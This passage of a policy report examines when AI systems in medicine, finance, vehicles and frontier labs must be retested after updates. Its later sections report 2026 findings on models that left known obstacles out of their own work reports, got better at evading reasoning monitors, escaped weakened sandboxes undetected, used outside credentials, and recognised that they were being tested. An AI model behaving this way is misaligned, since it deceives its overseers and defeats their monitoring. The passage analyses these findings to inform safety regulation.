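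If a model misses a limit and the company cannot resolve the failure, the FDA recommends that the plan require the company to record the failure and not make the change. The company may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Under this exception, a company that kept testing a poor model would eventually pass by luck, and the FDA asks companies how they will avoid overfitting to test cases they reuse. Under Therapixel's plan, if the unretrained model fails on GE images, the company can include GE in the second change and retrain the model for it.

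Therapixel could not release the failed version without a new 510(k), because a significant change that departs from the plan requires one. Selling the device without it makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the Act, and the FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

When a change passes, Therapixel emails users at least two weeks before installing it, and they can opt out before then. Customers of general-purpose models rarely have this choice. However, some hospitals may keep using an older version, which the company then also has to monitor.

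Therapixel supported its clearance with three studies showing that radiologists read mammograms better with MammoScreen than without it, but the plan requires repeat tests of only the software by itself. Those tests would not detect a retrained model that kept its AUC but influenced radiologists differently, for example by placing its marks in more distracting positions.

Another company has described updating its software, Fibresolve, under a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly rules out). The company also had to show that the new version performed no worse than the previous one in subgroups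 of patients, which is a stricter condition than an average alone.

A change plan does not cover every change a company may later want to make. In March 2026, Therapixel submitted a new 510(k) for MammoScreen 5, and the FDA (2026) cleared the device sixteen weeks later without a change plan. The FDA authorises each plan for a particular device, so the company could not assume that version 4's plan would cover version 5.

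### Performance tests and attacks

None of Therapixel's limits involves an attack. The test images are ordinary mammograms, and the AUC measures how well the model ranks them. These tests don't measure whether someone could hide a tumour by altering an image, and retraining could make this easier while the AUC improved.

Adversarial testing of medical devices falls under separate US cybersecurity rules, in section 524B of the same Act and the FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices. In its advice on change plans, the FDA refers companies to that guidance and asks what cybersecurity checks they will use when they install an update and what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting training or test data. If a model learns from hospitals' data, an attacker who tampers with that data could corrupt the next version without touching the current one. The FDA also recommends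 testing difficult cases, but an unusual mammogram is a different problem from an image altered to deceive the model.

A company could include adversarial tests, with a pass mark, in its own modification protocol. For a device that reads free text, the protocol could require the new version to resist at least as many hidden instructions as the old one. The change-plan guidance does not call for such tests, but if the FDA authorised a protocol that included them, the company would have to run them to rely on the plan.

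### Monitoring, and devices that stay the same

A change plan permits changes but does not require them, and the FDA does not count failing to make a planned change as a deviation. A company that does not change its model therefore has no retest to run under the plan, even if the patients or the hospital's scanners have changed.

The FDA expects companies to monitor a device's safety and performance as they make planned changes. It asks how they will link adverse events to particular versions, detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and decide when to return to an earlier version. Under section 515C, it can also require a company's plan for changes to include notification if the device does not work as intended.

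Reports of harm are a poor way to detect a slow decline in a tool's performance. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual deterioration, because such deterioration is not a reportable event. Suppose six in every thousand women screened have cancer, and a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 86%. The tool then misses one more cancer for roughly every 4,200 women screened, and the radiologist may still catch it. Any single hospital is unlikely to notice the decline. A company that regularly ran the tool on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses would be much more likely to detect it.

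### How many devices have a plan

Few companies have used the new route. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and concluded that companies face barriers nobody has yet identified.

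The low figure does not show that the other companies update their models without permission. *AEGIS* describes AI devices on the market as generally locked, meaning they don't learn in use and any later change needs controlled validation. A company that expects to retrain once every few years may prefer to file a new 510(k) at that point, since it can't know in advance exactly what it will want to change. A plan is more useful to a company that adds scanners or data every few months.

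The public can't always see what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the plans had a reported list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Only 72% had all four reported. The missing parts may be in the confidential submission, but a hospital choosing between two products can't compare their pass marks unless both sets are public. MammoScreen's published limits show that a company can disclose them.

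Some of this is now binding for software that takes measurements from medical images and has a predetermined change control plan. *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, a US federal rule published in June 2026 and included in the online regulations (eCFR), requires the company to document the planned changes and the methods for testing them, and to assess their risks. The labelling must include a version history, the device's current performance and a description of the changes made. The rule does not set numerical pass marks, so these still come from each company's plan.

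### Devices built on a rented language model

A change plan is written on the assumption that the company controls when its model changes, but a company that builds a device on a language model run by someone else may not have that control. According to FDA slides on devices that use generative AI, such a device may need De Novo classification as a new type. The agency may also impose special requirements, such as a plan for monitoring performance after release.

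Suppose a company sells a device that drafts radiology reports using a model rented from a supplier, and the supplier replaces the model overnight. The FDA's test for whether a change "in a device" requires a new 510(k) does not depend on who made the change. The replacement could clearly affect the device's effectiveness, so the company might need a new submission for a change it did not choose and may not have noticed. The EU vendor whose hiring tool receives an unannounced update has a similar problem, but it can carry out the new assessment itself, whereas the device company might have to wait for the FDA.

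A change plan would help only if the company could test each new version before patients' reports depended on it. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the new version is in use before the company can test it. The company would probably need a contract that lets it stay on one version until it has finished its tests. It would also have to describe the replacement precisely, since the FDA wants specific changes that it can assess in advance. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". A named successor with fixed pass marks might qualify, but "any later version from the same supplier" probably would not.

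Suppliers retire old models, so a device company also has reason to negotiate a notice period long enough for its own testing and for an FDA review in case the new version does not satisfy the plan. If the review took as long as MammoScreen 5's, it would add sixteen weeks. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids this problem but must maintain the model itself.

### The European Union

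Articles 83 to 86 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) cover post-market surveillance, including periodic safety reports. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the MDR. The MDR handles changes mainly through the company's quality system and oversight by the notified body that certifies the device. The official guidance document MDCG 2020-3 covers changes only for devices that remain on sale under older certificates during a transition period.

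Once the AI Act's rules reach medical devices in August 2028, a company that retrains a mammography model for the EU market may therefore have to check both whether it planned the change in its first conformity assessment (for the AI Act) and what its quality system and notified body require for the change (for the MDR). Planning the change does not by itself settle what the MDR requires, so the company would be wise to show the notified body its plan before it starts retraining.

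*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the FDA's change plan as the most developed model from outside the EU for the kind of plan that the AI Act allows. It also cites principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators published jointly in 2023, under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. An FDA-authorised plan has no legal force in Europe, but a company that has already specified its test data, pass marks and fallback for the FDA could reuse them in its EU technical documentation. A notified body could then check a retrained model against pass marks that the company set before it knew the result.

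## Finance and road vehicles: scheduled attacks and controlled software updates

Companies that sell AI models mostly decide for themselves when an update requires new adversarial testing, but banks and carmakers have less freedom. In the EU, the most important banks must let testers attack their live systems at least every three years, even if they have changed nothing. A carmaker must check every software update before release for effects on anything a public authority has approved. Legislators did not write either set of rules for AI models, but both can apply to AI in a bank or a car.

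### DORA's testing duties

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which aims to protect banks, insurers and other financial firms against cyberattacks and computer failures, has applied since January 2025. Its text on EUR-Lex requires all but the smallest firms to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent but may be the firm's own staff. The firm chooses the tests. DORA's examples range from penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, to questionnaires, so a yearly test may involve no attack.

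Threat-led penetration testing is much more demanding. Specialists study the criminals or hostile states most likely to target a particular firm, and testers then imitate those attackers' methods against the firm's live systems. The test covers a bank's people, processes and technologies (ECB, 2025), so testers may try to trick an employee as well as look for faulty software. Designated firms must be tested at least every three years, although their authority can ask for a shorter or longer interval.

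*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which firms must take part. They include systemically important banks and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a listed firm or add an unlisted one. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, expects the rule to affect few companies and considers it highly unlikely to cover any that have not already been tested under TIBER-DE, an earlier German scheme.

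DORA also imposes a duty triggered by software changes on central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and the seller in a trade. They must assess vulnerabilities before deploying or redeploying software that supports their critical functions. A scan for known flaws might satisfy this duty, so it does not guarantee adversarial testing of each new version.

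### One threat-led test from start to finish

Suppose an authority notifies a large bank that a test is due. The stages are as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank proposes which functions to test, and the authority approves the scope | Up to 6 months from notification |
| Threat intelligence | Outside specialists identify likely attackers, and the bank selects at least three scenarios | Usually about 4 weeks |
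| Attack | Testers attack the live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay | The testers and the bank's defenders write reports and go through the attack together | Up to 10 weeks |
| Repair plan | The bank sends the authority its main findings and a plan for fixing the faults | 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports |
| Attestation | The authority confirms that the test met the requirements | No set deadline |

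If the bank used all the time allowed and the authority answered immediately, the stages before attestation would take about 60 weeks.

The bank must list the systems behind its critical functions, including those it rents from suppliers. Its management, and then the authority, must approve the proposed scope. This prevents the bank from quietly leaving out a system that it expects to fail. By contrast, a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice decides for itself which parts of an old assessment to reuse.

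Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, because the staff who defend its systems would be more alert than usual if they knew. The testers report to the control team and the authority every week. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them examine the later stages of an attack, for instance by giving them access to an internal network. The 12-week minimum is three times the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example of adequate testing time.

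The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must use external testers for every third test. A firm tested every three years might therefore have an external team only once in nine years. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. A firm can depart from these requirements in exceptional circumstances if it deals with the added risk.

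The attestation confirms that the bank carried out the test properly, not that its systems are secure. A bank could suffer a serious break-in during the test and still receive the attestation. The bank must check for itself that it has fixed the faults, and the next threat-led test may be three years away.

### Whether the test reaches an AI model

An AI model in a bank can fall within a threat-led test if it supports a critical or important function and the approved scope includes that function. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) supports this reading by treating the model itself as software that DORA covers, but the guidance is not binding and expressly leaves out threat-led tests.

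Even when a model is in scope, the testers do not have to attack it. Suppose a bank uses a model to block fraudulent payments, and the testers' goal is to send a payment without permission. They might craft a payment that the model mistakes for a normal one, or steal an employee's password and switch the model off. Either method would achieve the goal, but only the first would test whether the model resists manipulation. An assistant that drafts staff emails is less likely to be in scope, since it probably supports no critical function.

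BaFin suggests more direct tests outside the threat-led scheme. Depending on how critical the system is, a bank could simulate attacks with poisoned training data or misleading inputs, or ask security experts to manipulate an AI assistant. These tests concern cybersecurity, and BaFin does not consider whether the model's mathematical method is sound. A chatbot could pass them and still give customers bad investment advice when no one is attacking it.

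Many banks rent their models, and BaFin warns that suppliers' unannounced changes make testing harder. DORA makes the bank responsible for getting a supplier to take part in a threat-led test. If an individual test could harm the supplier's other customers, several banks can agree to a pooled test, in which the supplier hires an external tester and one bank directs the work. Ten banks that use the same language model could then share one test instead of each attacking it separately. But if the supplier replaced the model a month later, the banks would not have to repeat the pooled test on the new version.

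### Changes between the scheduled tests

A bank must still test ordinary software changes. Further rules under DORA, also on EUR-Lex, require financial firms to test and approve systems before use and after maintenance, with more testing for more critical systems. For every change to software or security settings, a firm must verify that its security requirements are still met, record the change and plan how to reverse it. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request or make it.

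If a bank retrained its fraud model, these rules would require a controlled test of the new version, but they would not necessarily require anyone to attack it. They allow emergency changes if the bank has safeguards for them and assesses them afterwards. Central counterparties and securities depositories must also test their systems under simulated stress after significant changes.

### US guidance on revalidating bank models

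US banking agencies revised their advice on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to validate models, which means checking that they perform as expected and finding their limits. How often a bank validates a model should depend on, among other things, how often and how extensively the model changes. The guidance does not set a date or name a specific change that triggers a new validation. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, but may start using it earlier if the business need is urgent and the bank adds suitable controls, such as limits on use.

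The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice to national banks, also rescinded the earlier guidance.

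The guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of a loan default. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI, including chatbots built on language models, because it is new and changing quickly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools remain subject to general expectations about risk management, and that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use them. For now, a bank that replaces the language model behind its chatbot has no specific US guidance on when to validate the new one.

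### UN Regulations 155 and 156

A carmaker needs a public authority's approval before selling a new type of vehicle in the EU and many other places that apply UN vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity, and No. 156 covers software updates. The EU has applied both to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not take part in this system, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

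Regulation 155 requires the maker to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding risks, testing vehicles and responding to attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The maker must also assess the risks to each vehicle type and test that type's defences before approval. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, then tests a sample of the defences.

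After approval, Regulation 155 requires the maker to keep its risk assessment current and report to the authority or technical service at least once a year. The report must cover new attacks and confirm that the defences still work. If the maker's reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. The regulation does not set an interval for new penetration tests, so a maker might base its yearly confirmation on monitoring data and analysis. The Code requires more frequent reports, every six months, for the most capable AI models.

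Under Regulation 156, the maker needs a separate certificate for the way it manages software updates, which also lasts for at most three years. Before releasing an update, the maker must assess and record whether it would:

- affect a system that the authority has approved, or a property on which the approval depends
- add or enable a function that was not available when the authority approved the vehicle
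- affect another system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

If the update affects an approved property, the maker must seek a new approval or an extension of the existing one. An identification number called an RXSWIN links the approved system to its software. The "X" stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation. The maker must keep a register of the software versions that each number covers, so that an inspector can check whether a car has the right software.

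### An over-the-air update to driving assistance

Suppose a company's cars have a system that keeps them in lane, approved under UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance. The company wants to send the cars an update over the internet. It contains a retrained model for recognising lane markings and a new function that changes lanes when the driver signals. The company would proceed as follows:

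1. It identifies the cars with suitable cameras and confirms that the update works with their existing software.
2. It compares the update with the approval. The lane-change function was not part of the approved system, so the company records that the update affects the approval.
3. It applies for an extension and supplies evidence that the new function meets Regulation 171. The authority may require more tests. The company also considers whether an attacker could trigger a lane change, and notifies the authority if the update affects the car's cybersecurity under Regulation 155.
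4. Once it has the extension, it changes the car's R171SWIN and updates the register.
5. It tells owners what the update does and installs it when the car has enough power and can do so safely. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

The decision is harder if the company sends only the retrained model, without the new function. Suppose the new model recognises 99.7% of lane markings in the company's tests, up from 99.5%, but its recognition rate in heavy rain falls from 98% to 95%. If the approval depended on tests in dry weather, the company might conclude that no approved property had changed. It should still record the effect on safe operation, but the authority might not test the new model. The R171SWIN could also stay the same, because the company has to change it only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval.

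The company also would not necessarily test the retrained model against attacks, such as stickers placed on a road to make the model see a false lane. Regulation 155 lists the manipulation of sensor data among its threats and gives the example of a magnet held near a sensor. It does not specifically mention images designed to deceive a trained model, so the company has to recognise that danger in its own risk assessment.

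### Fixed dates or a check on every update

DORA requires threat-led tests on a set schedule, while Regulation 156 requires carmakers to classify each software update before release. As with the yearly assessment in Colorado's repealed act, a bank cannot avoid a scheduled test by calling its changes minor.

Three years between test attacks is a long time for AI, however. A bank that replaced its fraud model every month would use 36 versions in that time. A 12-week attack would overlap with about three of them, and the testers might not attack any of those. DORA's ordinary change controls apply to all 36 versions, but they allow much weaker tests.

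Attackers' tools can also change greatly between tests. In 2026, the ECB gave banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled cyberthreats, according to GRIP, a compliance news service. Canepa reports that the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, told banks to prioritise protecting internet-facing systems, when central banks were concerned about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and other new models. A supervisor can therefore respond between scheduled tests, but requesting a plan is much less thorough than a 12-week attack.

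Threat-led tests also occupy skilled testers, bank staff and officials for months, and an attack on a live system can crash it or expose customers' data. The European Commission therefore wants to restrict the tests to firms for which they are justified. Most financial firms will never have one, even if they depend heavily on AI.

Regulation 156 requires less work for each minor update and covers far more of them. It also involves the authority before an important change is released, when the authority can still block a bad one. However, the maker has to assess every update, and waiting for an approval extension can delay an improvement that would make the car safer. A maker might also combine several changes to avoid repeated applications, which would leave drivers with known faults for longer.

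The maker is also the first to decide which updates matter, so a mistake can keep a dangerous change from reaching the authority. This is a particular problem for retrained models, whose behaviour can change in situations the approval tests did not include. The authority can examine the maker's records and procedures, at the latest when the three-year certificate is due for renewal, but by then the update may have been in use for years.

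## The same changes under every rule

Several of these laws can apply to the same modification, and they often differ on whether the developer must repeat adversarial testing. The table applies the main AI rules to seven events. It assumes a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and is large enough that every duty in California's and New York's laws applies to it. The high-risk column covers a hiring tool whose provider had not planned the change, and assumes the high-risk rules are in application, which happens in December 2027. The Chinese column covers a chatbot open to the public.

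"If material" means the company must run a new adversarial test only if it judges the event significant enough under the rule's own wording. "If promised" means the statute requires no test, but the company's published framework may.

| Event | Article 55 and the Code | EU high-risk rules | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened safety filter | If material | If material | If promised | No |
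| Rewritten system prompt | If material | If material | If promised | No |
| New computer-use tool | If material | If material | If promised | No |
| Further training, sold as a point release | If material | If material | If promised | If material |
| Doubled computation per answer | If material | If material | If promised | No |
| A customer's fine-tune | No, unless very large | If material | No | If material |
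| New attack on an unchanged model | If material | If material | If promised | No |

No rule automatically requires a new adversarial test after an ordinary update. The only firm duty in the table applies to customers that fine-tune a model with systemic risk using more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which few will do.

Where the answer is "if material", the company first decides whether the change is material. The AI Office or a market surveillance authority can dispute that decision if it learns of the change.

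The table omits Colorado's new law and the rules for other sectors because every entry for them would be "no". Colorado requires a notice. A medical device company may have to repeat its accuracy tests after retraining a model, and a bank must test a retrained fraud model before using it, but neither test has to include an attack. A carmaker must check each update against the vehicle's approval. The EU's threat-led tests do attack a bank's live systems, but none of the seven events automatically makes the next test due sooner.

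### Where the answers diverge most

The rules differ most on the customer's fine-tune. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes the language model in its hiring tool on its own past hiring decisions, using about 10¹⁸ operations. That is far below the Commission's threshold, so the retailer has no duties for the model. But if the fine-tune affects the hiring tool's accuracy, the retailer may have substantially modified a high-risk system. If so, it becomes the tool's provider and must carry out a new conformity assessment, which includes showing that the tool resists manipulation.

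The two EU answers differ because one rule depends on how much computation the change used and the other on the change's effects. A fine-tune can therefore require a full assessment in a CV-ranking tool but none in a general chatbot, even if it removes the chatbot's refusals. In California, the retailer is probably not a frontier developer and so has no duty to retest. China's standard applies to whoever runs a public service, so a company that fine-tuned the model behind its own chatbot would have to determine whether the update was important.

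The rules also treat a loosened filter very differently. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. If Anthropic gave the public Fable with Mythos's filters, the weights would stay the same, but the public could do much more harm with it. Under the Code, this change would almost certainly undermine the justification for the release. China's test would give the same score, because it measures the model's output before any filter. In California, the company could argue that it had not modified the model.

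Smaller adjustments to filters are common and harder to judge. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous version's, and both can be true. Suppose an old filter blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 450. The 550 requests it no longer blocks may all be harmless, or some may be dangerous. The total doesn't show which, so someone has to attack the new filter to find out. Anthropic reported such attacks for the previous version in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It described retuning its filters to block fewer harmless requests and said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

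The Code expressly lists doubling the computation per answer as an example of a relevant change, while the other rules don't mention it. A developer can avoid much of the problem by testing several settings at the start. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots performance across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. If a company later doubles the default effort but stays within the range it has tested, it already knows roughly what the model can do. In one of the Code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues write that assessments should cover, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the computing resources available when the model answers and the software around it. Similarly, a developer that expects to add a computer-use tool, which lets a model operate a computer by clicking and typing, can test the model with it before the first release.

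Rules that depend on a modification do not apply when a new attack is discovered against an unchanged model. Under the Code, such an attack can be a reason for a full assessment, but for the hiring tool, only the provider's monitoring duty could require a new test. China's standard requires no new assessment.

### Change, calendar and evidence

A change-based trigger makes the developer test a new version before users receive it. The Code, the FDA's rules and the UN vehicle rules mainly work this way. This trigger suits the first five events in the table, because the developer plans them. It misses new attacks and changes that a supplier makes without notice. It also fails when the developer wrongly considers a change minor, or when several minor changes add up.

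A calendar eventually catches all of these, because nobody has to notice or classify anything. Its weakness is delay. If tests take place every *T* months and a harmful change is equally likely to arrive at any time, the average wait until the next test is:

$$\frac{T}{2}$$

Under a fixed schedule, a modified model waits an average of three months for its next test if tests happen every six months, and 18 months if they happen every three years. A fixed schedule also means that companies use scarce testers on models that have hardly changed.

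A trigger based on evidence responds to incidents, published attacks and monitoring results. Anthropic followed this approach after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, when it began a large review of records from its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that this review uncovered the three break-ins by its models. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made Anthropic less certain.

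A rule that applied only to updates would not have prompted this review. But the evidence was already in Anthropic's records, and the company searched for it after a competitor's disclosure. Rules that require retesting when evidence of a fault appears will miss faults that nobody is looking for, and they often take effect only after something has gone wrong.

The designs work better together. Suppose a developer recognises 80% of harmful changes and tests them before release, and a six-monthly test finds the rest. Across all harmful changes, the average time in use is:

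$$0.2 \times 3\ \text{months} = 0.6\ \text{months}$$

That average is about 18 days, compared with three months under the calendar alone. With the change trigger alone, a fifth of the harmful changes would stay in use until someone complained. These figures are invented and assume that every test finds the fault, but they illustrate how much even an infrequent scheduled test can add to a company's own judgement. Of the rules in the table, only the Code uses all three triggers, and its six-monthly deadline has exceptions.

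### How much versions differed in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's main findings. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the new version performed similarly to the old one. But it differed in several ways:

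- It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work.
- It showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test.
- In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.
- OpenAI saw its resistance to jailbreaks fall and adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests.
- It was the first model OpenAI had released publicly that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

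The omissions also depend on the product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce them. A customer that uses the model without those instructions may see more omissions, and an engineer who shortened the instructions could bring the problem back without retraining the model. This is a good reason not to treat a rewritten system prompt as trivial.

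Anthropic's results changed much more between versions. The company measured how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

A different sandbox test, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a less reassuring result. AISI had models try to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives figures for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts.

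These results are compatible because Anthropic measured how often the model strayed outside the sandbox, while AISI measured how well it avoided detection when told to try. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to misbehave than Mythos 5 but harder to catch than earlier models when it does. A company that ran only one of these tests would have misjudged how much had changed.

### Whether a materiality test would have caught the differences

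A company that uses a materiality test has to decide whether a change matters before it has fully tested the new version. At that point it knows how much further training it has done and usually has some benchmark scores, but neither would have reliably predicted the results above. The amount of training doesn't show whether the model's conduct has improved or worsened, and the version names "5" and "5.2" don't indicate a twelvefold difference.

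A rule that required more testing only after a large change in the average score could also have missed the omissions and the weaker resistance to jailbreaks, because GPT-6.2 Astra matched its predecessor on most alignment tests.

A rule based on capabilities would have worked better here. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a new risk level for self-improvement, so OpenAI could hardly have called the update minor, and a full assessment would have included attacks on its safeguards. But capabilities and safeguards can change separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card reported that the "thinking" version resisted jailbreaks better than its GPT-5.1 counterpart, while the "instant" version did worse. The company attributed part of the decline to grading errors and the rest to a regression in handling some requests about illicit activity, which it planned to investigate for future updates.

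Even a measured increase in capability is hard to classify without a threshold set in advance. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a biology exercise in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. That is an increase of almost 80%, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher figure would have changed it, and doubts that the method would detect a dangerous step in time.

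OpenAI discovered the fall in jailbreak resistance because it ran jailbreak tests. The practical answer is therefore to run a small, fixed set of tests on every update and let the results decide whether a full assessment is due. How small the set can be depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs that each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates:

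$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{\delta^2}$$

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates and *δ* is the difference between them. For rates of 39% and 3.1%, *n* is only about 21, so a quick test would probably have revealed the change in sandbox behaviour. Detecting a rise in a dangerous failure from 1% to 2% would take about 2,400 runs of each version. A quick test can therefore miss an increase in rare failures, which may be the most serious ones. It also covers only the behaviour that someone thought to include, which was the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

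### Full retests and frequent updates

A full retest before every update would be too slow for companies that change their models often. If a company rewrote its system prompt every week and each test took 20 business days, the Code's example, it would have four tests running at once. Testing is also becoming harder. AISI's testers could still bypass every system they tested, but the UK government reported that they needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules), compared with minutes for the previous generation of models.

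The objection is much weaker for named releases. Anthropic published the system card for version 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released version 5.2 on 9 November, 49 business days later, which leaves room for a 20-day test. The companies already test extensively at this pace. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities and on the threats its safeguards must withstand, even though the release was only a point upgrade.

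A retest after a smaller change need not be full. The Code lets a company reuse results that are still appropriate, and Samwald and colleagues also recommend that developers share evaluation methods and infrastructure to save effort. A company that changes only its biology filter can spend a few days attacking that filter and keep its other results.

### Changes that outsiders cannot see

A duty to retest a modified model is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows the model has changed. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 system card that it continually updates its models, so its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the scores it published earlier. A reader who sees two different scores for one model can't easily tell whether the test or the model changed.

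Outside testers may also examine a version that the public never receives. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that after some early reviewers criticised GPT-6.2 for getting stuck in loops and ending tasks too soon, OpenAI suggested that they had missed last-minute improvements. That may be true, but changes made after reviewers have finished can also introduce faults.

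Lawmakers could easily reduce some of this secrecy by extending Colorado's duty to keep version identifiers and changelogs to cover general-purpose models. Regulators could also rerun the same questions regularly, as the hiring tool's vendor might, and ask the developer about any sudden change in the answers. According to the UK government, AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment, so it can compare the product on sale with the version it tested earlier. Such comparisons are most useful when the developer discloses which version is running.

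### Models that recognise a test

Repeat tests are less informative if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found some of these properties weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

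Testers can't always rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this may also recognise a test without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

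A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate the two by examining the model's internal activity. The evidence connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% of those for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

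This matters for the sandbox results, because part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% might come from test recognition. A rough calculation shows how much it could explain. Suppose that Mythos 5 never recognised the test, that Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying tendency of 39%, and that recognition completely prevents the behaviour in a share *a* of scenarios. The observed rate is then:

$$r = 39\% \times (1-a)$$

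If *a* is 43%, as in the audit, the observed rate would be about 22%. To bring it down to 3.1%, recognition would have to prevent the behaviour in about 92% of scenarios. This is only a rough guide because the audit and the sandbox test used different situations, but it suggests that recognition alone probably does not explain the whole improvement. The 96% figure is high enough that it still could. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains why newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 in another test.

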